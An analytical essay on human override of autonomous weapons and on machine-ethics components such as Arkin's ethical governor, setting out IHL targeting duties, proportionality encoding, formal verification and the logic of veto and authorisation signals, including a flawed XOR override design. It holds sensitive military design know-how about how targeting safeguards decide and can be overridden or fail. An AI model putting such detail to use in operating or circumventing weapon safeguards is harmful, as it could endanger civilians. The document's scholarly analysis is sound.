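# Human override of autonomous weapons and the design of machine-ethics components

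## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and the meaning of override

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had a few of these for decades, mostly for hitting radars or shooting down incoming missiles, and some newer models reportedly use artificial intelligence to pick out their targets. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to attacks with these weapons as it does to attacks with any other. Some researchers have also proposed building software into the weapon that checks each attack against the law before the weapon fires and blocks any that fail. A commander may disagree with the software's result. Human override is a person's power to set that result aside, and the weapon's designers must decide in advance how far that power extends.

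### Who selects the target

Much of the vocabulary comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023 and under review since the summer of 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is, so a weapon can be autonomous without being sophisticated, or sophisticated without being autonomous.

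In a semi-autonomous weapon, a human selects the target, or a specific group of targets, and the machine carries out the attack. The American Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small drone that can circle over an area before it dives onto a target and explodes. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators largely piloted its earlier versions and gave up control only at the final dive, though the drone could keep pursuing the selected target if its data link failed. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Patriot air-defence system works this way in its automatic mode, launching interceptors at incoming missiles unless the crew intervenes. Israel's Harpy drone has been able since the early 1990s to find and destroy enemy radar emitters without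 anyone supervising the individual strike. These three arrangements are usually described as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

Supervised and unsupervised weapons both count as autonomous here, because the weapon picks the target whether or not an operator can stop it. The label can depend on policy as much as on engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can run a whole mission alone, with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. In practice, according to Just Security, militaries reportedly use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Governments have lately leaned towards a different test. When a United Nations group of governmental experts settled on a working characterisation in September 2026, its chair stated for the record that the wording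 depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its purpose or primary function. By that test, the Altius would probably count as autonomous even when an operator approves every shot.

The idea of a human "selecting" a group of targets also has a weakness. The chair understood it to mean that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have chosen the specific group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a class of object and the system decides which members of the class to hit, the system is selecting the targets. Just Security describes a case that is harder to classify, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is not obvious that the original human selection still covers a lone tank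 under some trees.

Autonomous weapons are awkward for the law because of the gap between a human decision and its effect. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describe how these weapons apply force when something in the environment matches a target profile, a set of indicators that the sensors can recognise. The person who launches the weapon relies on assumptions about what will be there later, and does not necessarily know which target it will strike, or where or when.

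### The duties that bear on an attack

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and deals mainly with wars between states, sets out the rules on attacks more fully than any other treaty. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so defensive fire also counts as an attack. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. However, customary law, which binds states even if they haven't signed a treaty, includes the core of these duties, and the United States accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law.

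Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (Articles 48, 51 and 52). A gun crew may shell a tank in a farmyard but not the farmer's tractor. The tractor may become a military objective if soldiers use it to tow a howitzer, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection while doing so. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to presume that he is.

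An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Under the rule of proportionality, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) of the protocol, commanders must refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Destroying a single ammunition truck on an empty road raises no difficulty. If the same truck has stopped beside a crowded bus station, the likely civilian deaths would almost certainly be excessive. Commanders have to forecast both the harm and the advantage, and the protocol gives no formula for weighing one against the other, which is a large part of why people doubt that software can apply the rule.

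Article 57 adds precautions for those who plan or decide upon an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. The most important precaution for override is in Article 57(2)(b), which requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. For example, if an aircrew is about to bomb a railway bridge and a passenger train comes into view, the crew must hold off, even though the order was lawful when the commander gave it.

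Article 41 forbids attacks on people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whose wounds or sickness have left him incapable of defending himself, provided in each case that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A rifleman who drops his weapon and raises his hands is protected, as is a soldier lying unconscious in a ditch. This may be the hardest of the four duties for a machine, because the man's protection depends on a gesture or the state of his body, while his uniform and position are the same as they were ten seconds earlier, when he was a lawful target.

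All these duties fall on people and the states or armed groups they fight for. Article 48 applies to the parties to the conflict, and Article 57(2)(a) to those who plan or decide on an attack. The duty to cancel an attack is not expressly assigned to anyone, but lawyers commonly read it as applying to those who carry out the attack as well as those who ordered it. No provision places a duty on a weapon, so software that checks for compliance is a tool with which people meet or fail to meet their own obligations.

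That leaves open how much of the checking people may hand over to machines. Boulanin and colleagues find no general answer in IHL, and they trace the disagreement to two readings of it. On the first, a military may use any mixture of humans and machines so long as the expected and actual effects are lawful. On the second, the law also requires humans to do some of the evaluating. Under the first reading, the power to override can go to whichever makes fewer unlawful attacks, the human or the software. Under the second, a lower error rate is not enough to decide who gets that power, because humans must still do part of the evaluation.

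### Software that reasons from rules

A machine-ethics component is software that evaluates a system's proposed action against explicit ethical or legal rules before the system acts. The term "explicit" comes from a classification by the philosopher James Moor, which *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) uses as a starting point for its survey of 48 such machines. An aircraft autopilot is implicit in Moor's sense because its engineers built it to land passengers safely, but its program contains no premise about the value of their lives. In an explicit system, the normative premises appear in the program or in its reasoning, where an engineer or a lawyer can find them.

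Weapons can have either kind of safeguard. The US directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to break off or get further input from the operator. A designer can satisfy that with a clock and a map boundary, and the weapon will then stop at the boundary whether a tank or a school lies beyond it. An explicit component would hold something closer to a rule ("do not attack a medical unit unless it has lost its protection") and derive a conclusion by applying it to statements about the scene ("this building is a medical unit"). A commander who overrides this component acts against a conclusion about the law, rather than changing a setting as he would with the map boundary, and others can later examine the rule and the statement that produced the conclusion.

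The dispute over override does not depend on whether the machine is a moral agent. Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid that term, partly because philosophers disagree about what agency involves.

Dennis and Fisher (2018) report in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the field generally credits the first working example to the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech, whose ethical governor intercepts a weapon's lethal commands and blocks those that fail its rules. The governor works in two stages, and several later systems have a roughly similar structure. One part turns sensor data into statements in a logical form, and another tests them against the rules. A human can therefore disagree with the result for different reasons. He may think the statements are false, for example because he knows that the "school bus" on the camera is carrying rocket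 crews. Or he may accept every statement and still judge that the expected harm is not excessive.

Most of the systems that Dennis and Fisher review are reactive, meaning that they veto or rank actions that another part of the machine proposes. A few go further, such as a robot built at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that simulates what will happen next and leaves its own task to intercept a person heading into danger. In the proposals for weapons, the ethics component is reactive. It can withhold fire, but it does not look for attacks that might be legally preferable.

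### Stopping an attack and ordering one

A person can override the machine by stopping an attack it would otherwise make, or by ordering an attack that the machine-ethics component has blocked. Three signals are enough to describe both cases. The permit signal, G, is the component's output, and it is true when the component allows the weapon to fire. Authorisation, A, is a human command that the weapon may fire, even if the component has blocked it. A veto, V, is a human command that the weapon must not fire.

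| Permit signal G | Human command | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| True | A | Person and component agree that the weapon may fire |
| True | V | A person stops an attack that the component allows |
| False | V | Person and component agree that the weapon must not fire |
| False | A | A person orders an attack that the component has refused |

A and V are separate commands, and a human may send neither. What the weapon does then depends on the degree of supervision. A semi-autonomous weapon needs a human to choose the target, so it does not attack without A. A supervised weapon with an ethics component attacks if G is true, unless V arrives in time. An unsupervised weapon that is out of contact can receive neither command, so any human input has to be given before launch. A design also needs a rule for conflicting commands, such as when a commander sends A and an operator sends V.

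V corrects a false permission, in which the component allows an unlawful attack, and A corrects a false refusal, in which it blocks a lawful one. Either command can also cause harm if misused. Suppose the component has classified a building as a school and set G to false. The commander has a report that the pupils left last week and that a mortar team has moved in, so he sends A. This corrects a false refusal if the report is right, but if it is a week out of date, he has removed the only safeguard against an attack on a classroom.

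The law treats the two commands differently. V rests on the duty to cancel or suspend an attack in Article 57(2)(b), which may oblige a person to use it. Nothing in that article obliges anyone to continue an attack, so A has to rest on the commander's ordinary authority to fight and on the military need of the moment. Refusing to fire can also do harm, since a weapon that wrongly holds its fire against a rocket launcher leaves a town exposed to the launcher's rockets. Tolmeijer and colleagues remark of ethical machines in general that a decision not to act has a moral dimension too.

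This has led to four positions on authority over an attack. The first gives humans the final decision either way, so V stops an attack the component allows and A releases one it has refused. The second keeps the human veto but makes the component's refusal final, so when G is false, no A from anyone will fire the weapon. In the third, command consists of choosing the weapon and target and setting limits before release, and lawful use does not depend on a human being able to intervene afterwards. The fourth holds that a person must make the legal and moral judgement on each attack, and that no signal from a component can replace that judgement.

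## How an ethical governor checks an attack against the rules

How much weight to give a component's refusal depends partly on how the component reaches it. For weapons, the usual reference point is the ethical governor, and its published design is detailed enough to trace a single attack through it. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built the prototype in 2009 and ran it on a simulated drone.

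### A bottleneck before the weapon

The ethical governor is named after the mechanical governor that kept James Watt's steam engines running within safe bounds. On Arkin's robot, a behavioural controller turns sensor readings into proposed actions and actuators carry them out. The governor sits between the two, so a lethal action cannot reach the weapon without passing through it. If the action fails the governor's tests, the governor replaces it with a non-lethal one. In the prototype, this means the drone resumes its mission. The governor also reports the rule that blocked the action, so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else. This process runs only while someone has authorised lethal force, a military need exists and a person has accepted responsibility, which the responsibility advisor handles.

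The governor stores each rule as a constraint, a record with seven fields. One field marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation. Others give its origin (the law of war or the rules of engagement), its class, a short description, a full description, and whether it is active. The last field holds the rule's logical form, which the software tests against the facts. In the rule that protects cultural property, the prohibition applies if the system has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The descriptions let an operator read why the weapon did not fire, but the software does not use them in its reasoning.

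The law changes slowly, while orders change from mission to mission, so the governor stores them separately. It keeps constraints from the law of war in long-term memory, where changing them requires two-key permission, and constraints from a particular mission's rules of engagement in short-term memory. The designers also meant the "active" field to record operator overrides. Overriding the governor this way switches off a rule, which goes further than command A, described earlier, which releases one attack. An inactive constraint is left out of every later check on that mission unless somebody switches it back on.

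### From a proposed attack to a permit signal

When the controller proposes an attack, an evidence generator turns the sensor data, the proposed action and mission details into short statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the orders allow attacks). It posts them on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the rest of the governor reads. The governor rebuilds the blackboard each time the controller proposes a lethal action, so an ambulance that has driven up since the last proposal can change the result. Dennis and Fisher point out that the published scenarios supplied the identification of the target in advance, so they test the reasoning but provide little evidence about the sensors.

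A logic interpreter then takes the active prohibitions and checks whether the statements on the blackboard make any of them true. A single true prohibition is enough to block the attack. If all of them are false, the interpreter turns to the obligations, and at least one of these must be true. An attack that passes both tests goes on to a proportionality check. In summary:

G = (every prohibition is false) AND (at least one obligation is true) AND (the attack is proportionate)

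To check proportionality, a collateral damage estimator searches for an acceptable combination of weapon and release position. It starts with the most effective weapon on board and considers each position from which the drone could release it. It rejects any position that would break a prohibition, then finds the remaining one with the least expected destruction. If that destruction is still too much for a target of this importance, the estimator repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon on board passes, the governor blocks the attack.

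This is close to the legal rule but differs in two ways. The estimator's total for destruction includes combatant casualties, which the legal calculation excludes. The search also stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result, so it does not go on to compare smaller weapons that could do the job with less harm to civilians. Article 57, however, requires attackers to choose their means with a view to minimising that harm.

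The prototype uses a table to determine whether an attack would cause too much collateral damage. Each target has a military necessity rating from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and the table gives the most collateral damage that each rating can justify.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin and his colleagues call these values purely hypothetical, and levels 3 and 4 are identical. The table mainly shows where judgement is needed, because somebody must still decide how many deaths count as "medium" and which targets deserve a 4.

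### Why the attack must be obligatory

The test for an obligation is the unusual part of the design. IHL prohibits many attacks but doesn't require any, so a governor that enforced only its prohibitions would permit every attack that broke no rule. A drone that found a lone enemy cook asleep in his truck could fire, even if nobody wanted him killed. Arkin and his colleagues instead let the weapon fire only if the mission orders require an attack on that kind of target, so someone in the chain of command must have put the requirement in writing beforehand.

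The drawback is that the governor refuses more attacks. Rules of engagement often permit a force to fire without requiring it to, and permission alone does not satisfy the test. If the staff forget to include a class of target in the orders, the governor will block attacks on it, however lawful or urgent they are.

Override is complicated by the fact that G can be false for reasons unrelated to the law. A commander who sends A when a prohibition from the law of war is true is overriding a conclusion that the attack is illegal. If he sends A because no order covers the target, he is only filling a gap in his own side's orders. Overriding a prohibition from the rules of engagement, such as the prototype's ban on attacks outside the mission boundary, is also a matter of his own side's orders rather than the law. The governor reports which constraint caused the refusal, and each constraint is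 labeled with its origin, so a designer could make refusals on legal grounds final and let A override the others. Much of the debate about whether a refusal should bind the commander treats G as a single verdict and misses this possibility.

### The cemetery and the convoy

In both published scenarios, a fixed-wing drone flies a set route, looking for groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks. It may attack only inside two kill zones. The researchers set the controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. They gave the targets a military necessity of 2 because the area contained no known high-priority targets.

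In one zone, the drone finds a muster, or gathering, of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposes an attack. The statements on the blackboard include that the system has identified the target, that it is a muster, that it is inside the kill zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark. The identification and the landmark together make the cultural prohibition true. The governor suppresses the attack without checking the obligations or the expected damage, and the drone flies on.

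The rule is stricter than the law it stands for, though many people would welcome that result. The constraint's full description prohibits attacks on cultural property, but its logical form prohibits attacks on anything near it. The engineers chose distance because they needed a test that a drone could carry out. Soldiers do not normally gain protection by standing in a cemetery, and damage to the graves would ordinarily be weighed in deciding whether the attack was proportionate. A commander could therefore reasonably call this a false refusal.

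In the other zone the drone identifies a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies at first, because the medical rule, as the prototype applies it here, depends on whether the attack would damage the hospital and not on how close the target is to it. An obligation to engage enemy convoys applies at this level of necessity, so the estimator searches for a release position. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital, which no level of necessity can justify, and those that would damage the apartment building, because a necessity of 2 permits only low collateral damage. It then finds a position that spares both buildings. No position completely removes the danger to the taxi, but the governor allows the attack, which may kill anyone inside the taxi.

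The outcome depends on the necessity value that a human chose before the drone took off. With a necessity of 1, the table would have allowed no collateral damage and the governor would have held fire. If the convoy turns out to be carrying an enemy general, the military advantage of hitting it rises sharply, but its necessity stays at 2 until somebody changes the setting.

### Whether proportionality can be put into numbers

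In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin describes his group's work as very preliminary. The first of the remaining "daunting problems" he lists is turning international protocols and battlefield ethics into a form a machine can use. More than a decade later, *Warfare* (2026) still describes a controversy over whether machines can meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality now or ever.

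Sceptics point to the number of subjective variables in a decision to attack. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following abstract rules is harder than people realise because of the heterogeneity of rules, semantic variation and the demands of global reasoning. The cemetery example illustrates some of the difficulty. "Near" a landmark has to mean a different distance for a machine gun than for a large bomb, and there is no obvious limit to the facts, such as a truce for the burial, that could bear on whether to fire. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) likewise treats proportionality as weighing threats against the risks of a response in the situation at hand, and expects this usually to involve some human control. IHL also requires *each* attack to meet the tests of distinction and proportionality, as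 *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, so a table that gives sensible answers on average would not be enough.

Armed forces already put numbers on civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models choose targets, bases its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm on the Non-combatant Casualty Value, a concept from American military practice. This shows that officers can work with figures. But the legal test is not a single ceiling, because five expected deaths may be excessive when the target is a truck but not when it is a headquarters.

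The most developed attempt to encode the test itself comes from a group in the Netherlands. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, start from the targeting cycle, the sequence in which commanders set goals, analyse targets, choose weapons, carry out the attack and assess the results. Lawyers' tests already come in at known points in this cycle. Kwik and his co-authors turn three of them into comparisons between the military advantage expected from an attack (MA) and the incidental harm to civilians (IH):

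- If two targets offer a similar MA, attack the one with the lower IH. This is the rule in Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I.
- An attack is proportionate if IH / MA ≤ p, where p is the point beyond which harm becomes excessive.
- Among the available weapons and methods, choose the one with the lowest IH / MA.

The rule for choosing a weapon is already an interpretation of the law. Suppose one method scores 1 for harm and 2 for advantage, and another scores 4 for harm and 10 for advantage. Their harm-to-advantage ratios are 0.5 and 0.4, so the formula favours the second method, which has the lower ratio but does four times the harm. Kwik and colleagues' defence is that the law requires only feasible precautions and lets a commander reject one that sacrifices too much advantage. A stricter lawyer would reply that the duty is to minimise harm, and that an advantage of 2 may be all the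 commander needs.

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, extend the scheme to uncertain outcomes. For each possible attack, the system lists the results that have a reasonable chance of occurring, scores every result, and weights the scores by probability:

expected score = Σ (probability of result × score of result)

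If an attack has a 0.8 chance of destroying a depot worth 10 and a 0.2 chance of achieving nothing, its expected advantage is 8. Machine learning may do some of the scoring, while the legal tests stay in explicit logic that people can inspect afterwards.

The model handles distinction more simply, by assuming a filter that removes attacks aimed at protected people and objects before the other tests begin. Zurek and colleagues expect such filters to be feasible soon for some tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, but concede that recognising a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities will be harder. Kwik and colleagues note that the setting also matters, because a weapon designed to operate underwater is not necessarily indiscriminate even if it is poor at telling military from civilian objects.

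The scores are the weak point. Any commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but not everyone will agree on how destroying a museum and its art compares with destroying a hotel full of guests. If the enemy's high command is meeting in one of those buildings, equally reasonable commanders may differ over whether to attack at all. Zurek and colleagues suggest that engineers could write a formula for the scores or train a model on outcomes that human annotators have rated. A commander could also supply the scores and leave only the comparison to the machine. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental verification of a formal model of this kind, but the 2023 paper still identifies scoring, not balancing, as the main technical and moral difficulty. Kwik and colleagues give no value for p.

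So engineers can encode the arithmetic of proportionality, but people must still use judgement to set the scores and p. Unless a commander supplies the scores on the spot, people make that judgement before they have seen the attack. I don't think this rules out the idea.

The law holds commanders to the standard of a reasonable attacker and accepts a range of answers, so a machine does not have to find a single correct ratio. Its designers could set p at the cautious end of the range, which would reduce false permissions but increase false refusals. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who can correct the refusals. A cautious p mostly delays a commander who can still send A, but if the refusal is final, it prevents every lawful attack that falls between the cautious p and the legal limit.

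### What a formal proof establishes

An error can also enter when a rule that everyone accepts is translated into software. The 2023 model replaces harm with a score for civilian welfare (Civ) that rises as harm falls. As printed, an attack passes the proportionality test if MA ≤ p × Civ. This means that if the harm to civilians stays the same, a greater military advantage (MA) makes the attack *harder* to justify. That is the reverse of the law and of the group's earlier formula, and is probably a mistake. A governor that ran the formula as printed could allow a bomb on a single lorry but refuse the same bomb on a headquarters, even if the civilian deaths were the same.

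The model has another, less obvious problem. The tests run side by side, and the test for minimising harm compares each attack with all the others, including those that another test excludes. Suppose the option with the best ratio uses a weapon that a treaty bans. It fails the treaty test, and every other option fails the minimisation test because a better ratio exists. The system then rejects every attack, even if one is lawful.

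Formal verification can catch mistakes like these if somebody thinks to state the right property. One form of it, model checking, tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a program. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied it to the Bristol robot's "consequence engine", which simulates the available actions and picks the least harmful. They rebuilt the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. A robot shared the grid with two "humans", each of whom had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

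The checker proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall into the hole. It could not prove that the same program always kept both humans safe, because although one never fell, the other fell with a probability of 71.8 per cent. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which left the hole between it and the human who sometimes fell.

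Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine on its own. They gave it four abstract actions and had the checker try every combination of four bad outcomes for each, 65,536 cases in all. The engine selected an action predicted to put a human in the hole only when every other action carried the same prediction. The engine therefore follows its ranking of outcomes without exception. The proof does not show that the simulator predicts correctly or that the ranking is good. The engine also does not consider context or check whether a harmless action now may leave it with only harmful ones later.

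Dennis and Fisher write that errors can enter when people express rules to reflect our values and when they program those rules. Proofs of this sort deal with the programming. Dennis and Fisher report a similar result for software that chooses between plans for an unmanned aircraft. The software selected a plan that violated an ethical principle only when all the other available plans were worse.

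A comparable proof for Arkin's governor would show that no lethal command gets through while an active prohibition is true on the blackboard. The proof would still hold if the blackboard mislabelled a hospital as a barracks. Model checking may be more useful for the override logic, where there are few signals and the desired behaviour is easy to state. For example, a checker could show that the control software never fires after receiving V, or that no sequence of human commands can release a shot while G is false.

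### Learned risk and explicit rules in 2026

Arkin's governor depends on people writing every rule in advance. Several designs from 2026 relax this requirement with learned estimates, graded penalties or a set of rules that can grow with experience. Their designers have tried them on robot arms, simulated agents and a therapy assistant, but not on weapons.

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, rely most heavily on learning. Their governor supervises a simulated robot arm. A language model, trained on a collection of everyday moral judgements, reads a written description of the task and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. The governor turns the estimate into a risk score:

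R = 0.6 × (probability of unsafe) + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance)

If R is below a threshold, the arm goes ahead; otherwise, it moves to a safe pose. The classifier was right about 73 per cent of the time. It missed 419 of 1,285 unsafe cases, or about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones. Its loss on held-out examples roughly tripled during training, a sign that it was memorising the training examples.

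Accuracy aside, the design bases a refusal on a risk score instead of a specific rule. "Neuro-symbolic" means a combination of learned models and explicit rules, but the symbolic part of the published algorithm is little more than the threshold for that score. When Arkin's governor refuses an attack under the cemetery rule, a commander can dispute the rule or the facts, but a risk score of 0.68 gives him no specific rule or fact to dispute.

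*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no veto with a graded correction. Its filter looks for an action close to the one the machine proposed that also keeps the penalty for broken norms low. The penalty can also rise with the system's uncertainty about whether an action is acceptable, and violations are added up over time. In one simulation, four agents crossing a shared space came too close to one another in 18.7 per cent of time steps. Checking each agent separately reduced this only to 17.9 per cent. Also scoring pairs of agents and the group as a whole reduced it to 2.4 per cent, but task completion fell from 96.4 to 91.5 per cent.

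That result may matter for drone swarms, where each drone's attack could be proportionate but the attacks together could still wreck a district. But a penalty is weaker than a prohibition. Unless the designers give the penalty enough weight, the filter may accept a small breach to stay close to the original action, which Arkin's hospital rule does not allow. Batzorig and colleagues also assume that somebody can specify the norms in advance, so the problem of encoding the law remains.

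*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that keeps the moral reasoning explicit and makes the rules easier to revise. A moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, a decision module picks the most useful of them, and a guard blocks anything else. Each rule is a reason for acting that holds unless a stronger reason defeats it. In one example, a therapy assistant begins with a rule to protect private data. When a patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves, the assistant keeps their location private and takes no action. An adviser then tells the system that it should have reported the risk, and the moral module adds a rule that puts preventing foreseeable harm above privacy.

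The adviser, who may be a human overseer or a committee of experts, has the final say over the rules. Unlike in A and V, the correction comes after the event and affects all later decisions. With a weapon, it would come too late for the people in the first attack. Jahn and colleagues have proof-of-concept implementations but no full evaluation yet.

Their handling of conflicts would also need to change before anyone used it in a weapon. If the patient also pleads for no intervention, the rule to report the danger conflicts with a rule to respect the patient's wishes. When no priority settles the conflict, the moral module treats both courses as permissible and leaves the choice to the decision module. In a weapon, the part of the system designed to complete the mission would then decide the hardest cases.

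## The case for letting humans override the machine in both directions

The group that built the ethical governor also designed a responsibility advisor, the software through which operators accept responsibility for a mission and can override the governor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the design. Operators can stop an attack that the governor allows (V) or release one that it has refused (A).

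The main argument for giving humans both powers is that a person may know something the machine does not, which could justify either stopping an attack or ordering one the machine has refused. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which is advisory, gives human command "ultimate control authority" over an unmanned system, partly because the operator may understand the situation better. It also recommends some machine refusals, such as rejecting a command that is not valid for the system's current state, or physical stops that keep a weapon from firing into its own vehicle. So even American safety engineers who insist on human control accept that a machine should sometimes disobey. Stopping a weapon from hitting its own vehicle is uncontroversial, but a refusal on legal grounds is harder to justify because the commander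 may understand the law or the facts better than the machine does.

### Accepting responsibility before a mission

Arkin and colleagues were answering critics who thought it would be unjust to blame anyone for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. Their solution is to make people accept responsibility explicitly, at four points:

- The author of the rules of engagement, and whoever translates them into a form the machine can use, take responsibility for the constraints.
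- The system verifies that military personnel are in charge, because civilian operators have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.
- The operator accepts responsibility for sending the weapon on a particular mission.
- Anyone who overrides the governor accepts responsibility for doing so.

The prototype deals mainly with the third of these, authorisation before a mission, which takes five steps. First, the operator enters his name, military ID number and date of latest training, and a server checks them. Second, he picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. Third, the advisor shows him, in plain language, each obligation to use lethal force, followed by related cases from the news, and he has to acknowledge the obligations one at a time. Fourth, the advisor does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name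 to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

The obligations get more attention because they authorise the weapon to fire, and the operator should already know the standing prohibitions from his training. The full design also requires the system to explain how it establishes military necessity, decides that someone is a combatant and works out a proportionate response. It would also show him what ethicists thought of similar missions in the past. An operator who has been shown all this can hardly claim that he did not know about a rule he later overrides.

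In a small feasibility test, an experimenter played a naive user who logged in and prepared two missions. The first was the cemetery scenario, from an Associated Press report of September 2006. The advisor correctly showed that the user was obliged to fire on the enemy but prohibited from firing near cultural property. The second came from footage of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three men laying a roadside bomb and were then instructed to kill the wounded survivor. For this mission, the advisor displayed the user's obligations towards prisoners.

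This showed that the software could display the right text. No soldier took part, and nobody tested an override. Arkin and colleagues were still investigating whether the advice made people more likely to follow the law. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), his final report to the US Army that September, lists the advisor as prototyped and demonstrated but gives no result on that question.

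### Two keys to fire, one to stop

If the governor refuses an attack and the operator wants to go ahead, the system first shows him every prohibition the attack would violate, with an explanation and any relevant expert opinion. He can read further, down to the law itself. He must acknowledge each violation before the system lifts that constraint, and he can lift one and leave the others in place. The system keeps checking for violations after the override, and if he is about to commit one, it warns him and makes him confirm before the weapon fires. It can also warn him that no order requires the attack.

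The operator cannot release the attack alone, because Arkin and colleagues require coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. They adapted this two-key rule from the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), under which a weapon should fire only after receiving two independent, validated messages in the right order, each produced by a separate action. But one operator can send both messages. The 2021 guide keeps the two messages and allows the "control entity" that sends them to be software. Two messages protect against a knocked switch or a corrupted signal, and Arkin and colleagues added the second person to catch bad decisions as well.

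How well this rule works depends on whether the two people judge independently. If each would approve one unlawful request in ten, and their errors are independent, both will approve only one in a hundred. But an operator and his immediate superior often rely on the same report, and the superior may write the operator's appraisal, so the true figure could be much closer to one in ten. The rule also blocks some justified releases. If each would approve nine justified requests in ten, again independently, both will approve only 81 in a hundred.

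Once the system accepts an override, it logs the event and immediately notifies higher authorities and legal counsel, including "International Authorities" and the American military's own lawyers. The notice does not delay the attack. It is meant to make operators think harder, since they know that lawyers will soon hear about the override. In *Ethical Robots*, a Communications of the ACM news article about the project, Arkin mentions only a message to military lawyers, for review after the action. That is probably more realistic, since few armed forces would agree to tell an outside body about an operation in progress.

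Stopping an attack is much simpler. One operator can do it from his console, without a second key or anything to read first. Arkin compares this control to a big red "don't shoot" button. The difference makes sense because a force can often resume an attack that it stopped by mistake, but cannot take back a missile. It also suits the duty to cancel an attack once it is apparent that the attack is illegal, since an operator who had to find his superior first could be too late.

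Arkin and colleagues' view that a robot, like a soldier, should refuse an unlawful order is in some tension with their design, which lets two people make the robot comply. They answer that an override turns the autonomous robot into an extension of the human soldier, and that the people who gave the command accept all responsibility for what it does. That may settle who is responsible for the attack, but the attack would still be unlawful.

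### One switch or separate signals

The design combines the governor's result with the operator's decision using an exclusive-or (XOR), a logical operation that gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

final permission = G XOR override

| Permit signal G | Override | Final permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | No | False | The weapon holds its fire |
| False | Yes | True | The operator releases a refused attack |
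| True | No | True | The weapon may fire |
| True | Yes | False | The operator stops an attack |

Override therefore has no fixed meaning, because it reverses whatever value G has. Arkin and colleagues do not discuss what happens if G changes while the operator is acting, so the analysis that follows, including the alternative formulas, is not theirs.

Suppose a drone is about to attack a truck and G is true. A bus pulls up next to the truck, and the operator reaches for the override to stop the attack. A fraction of a second before he presses the switch, the governor also detects the bus and G becomes false, so pressing the switch reverses the refusal and permits the attack.

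| Event | G | With one override switch | With a separate stop command V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone proposes an attack | True | May fire | May fire |
| The governor detects the bus | False | Must not fire | Must not fire |
| The operator acts to stop the attack | False | May fire | Must not fire |

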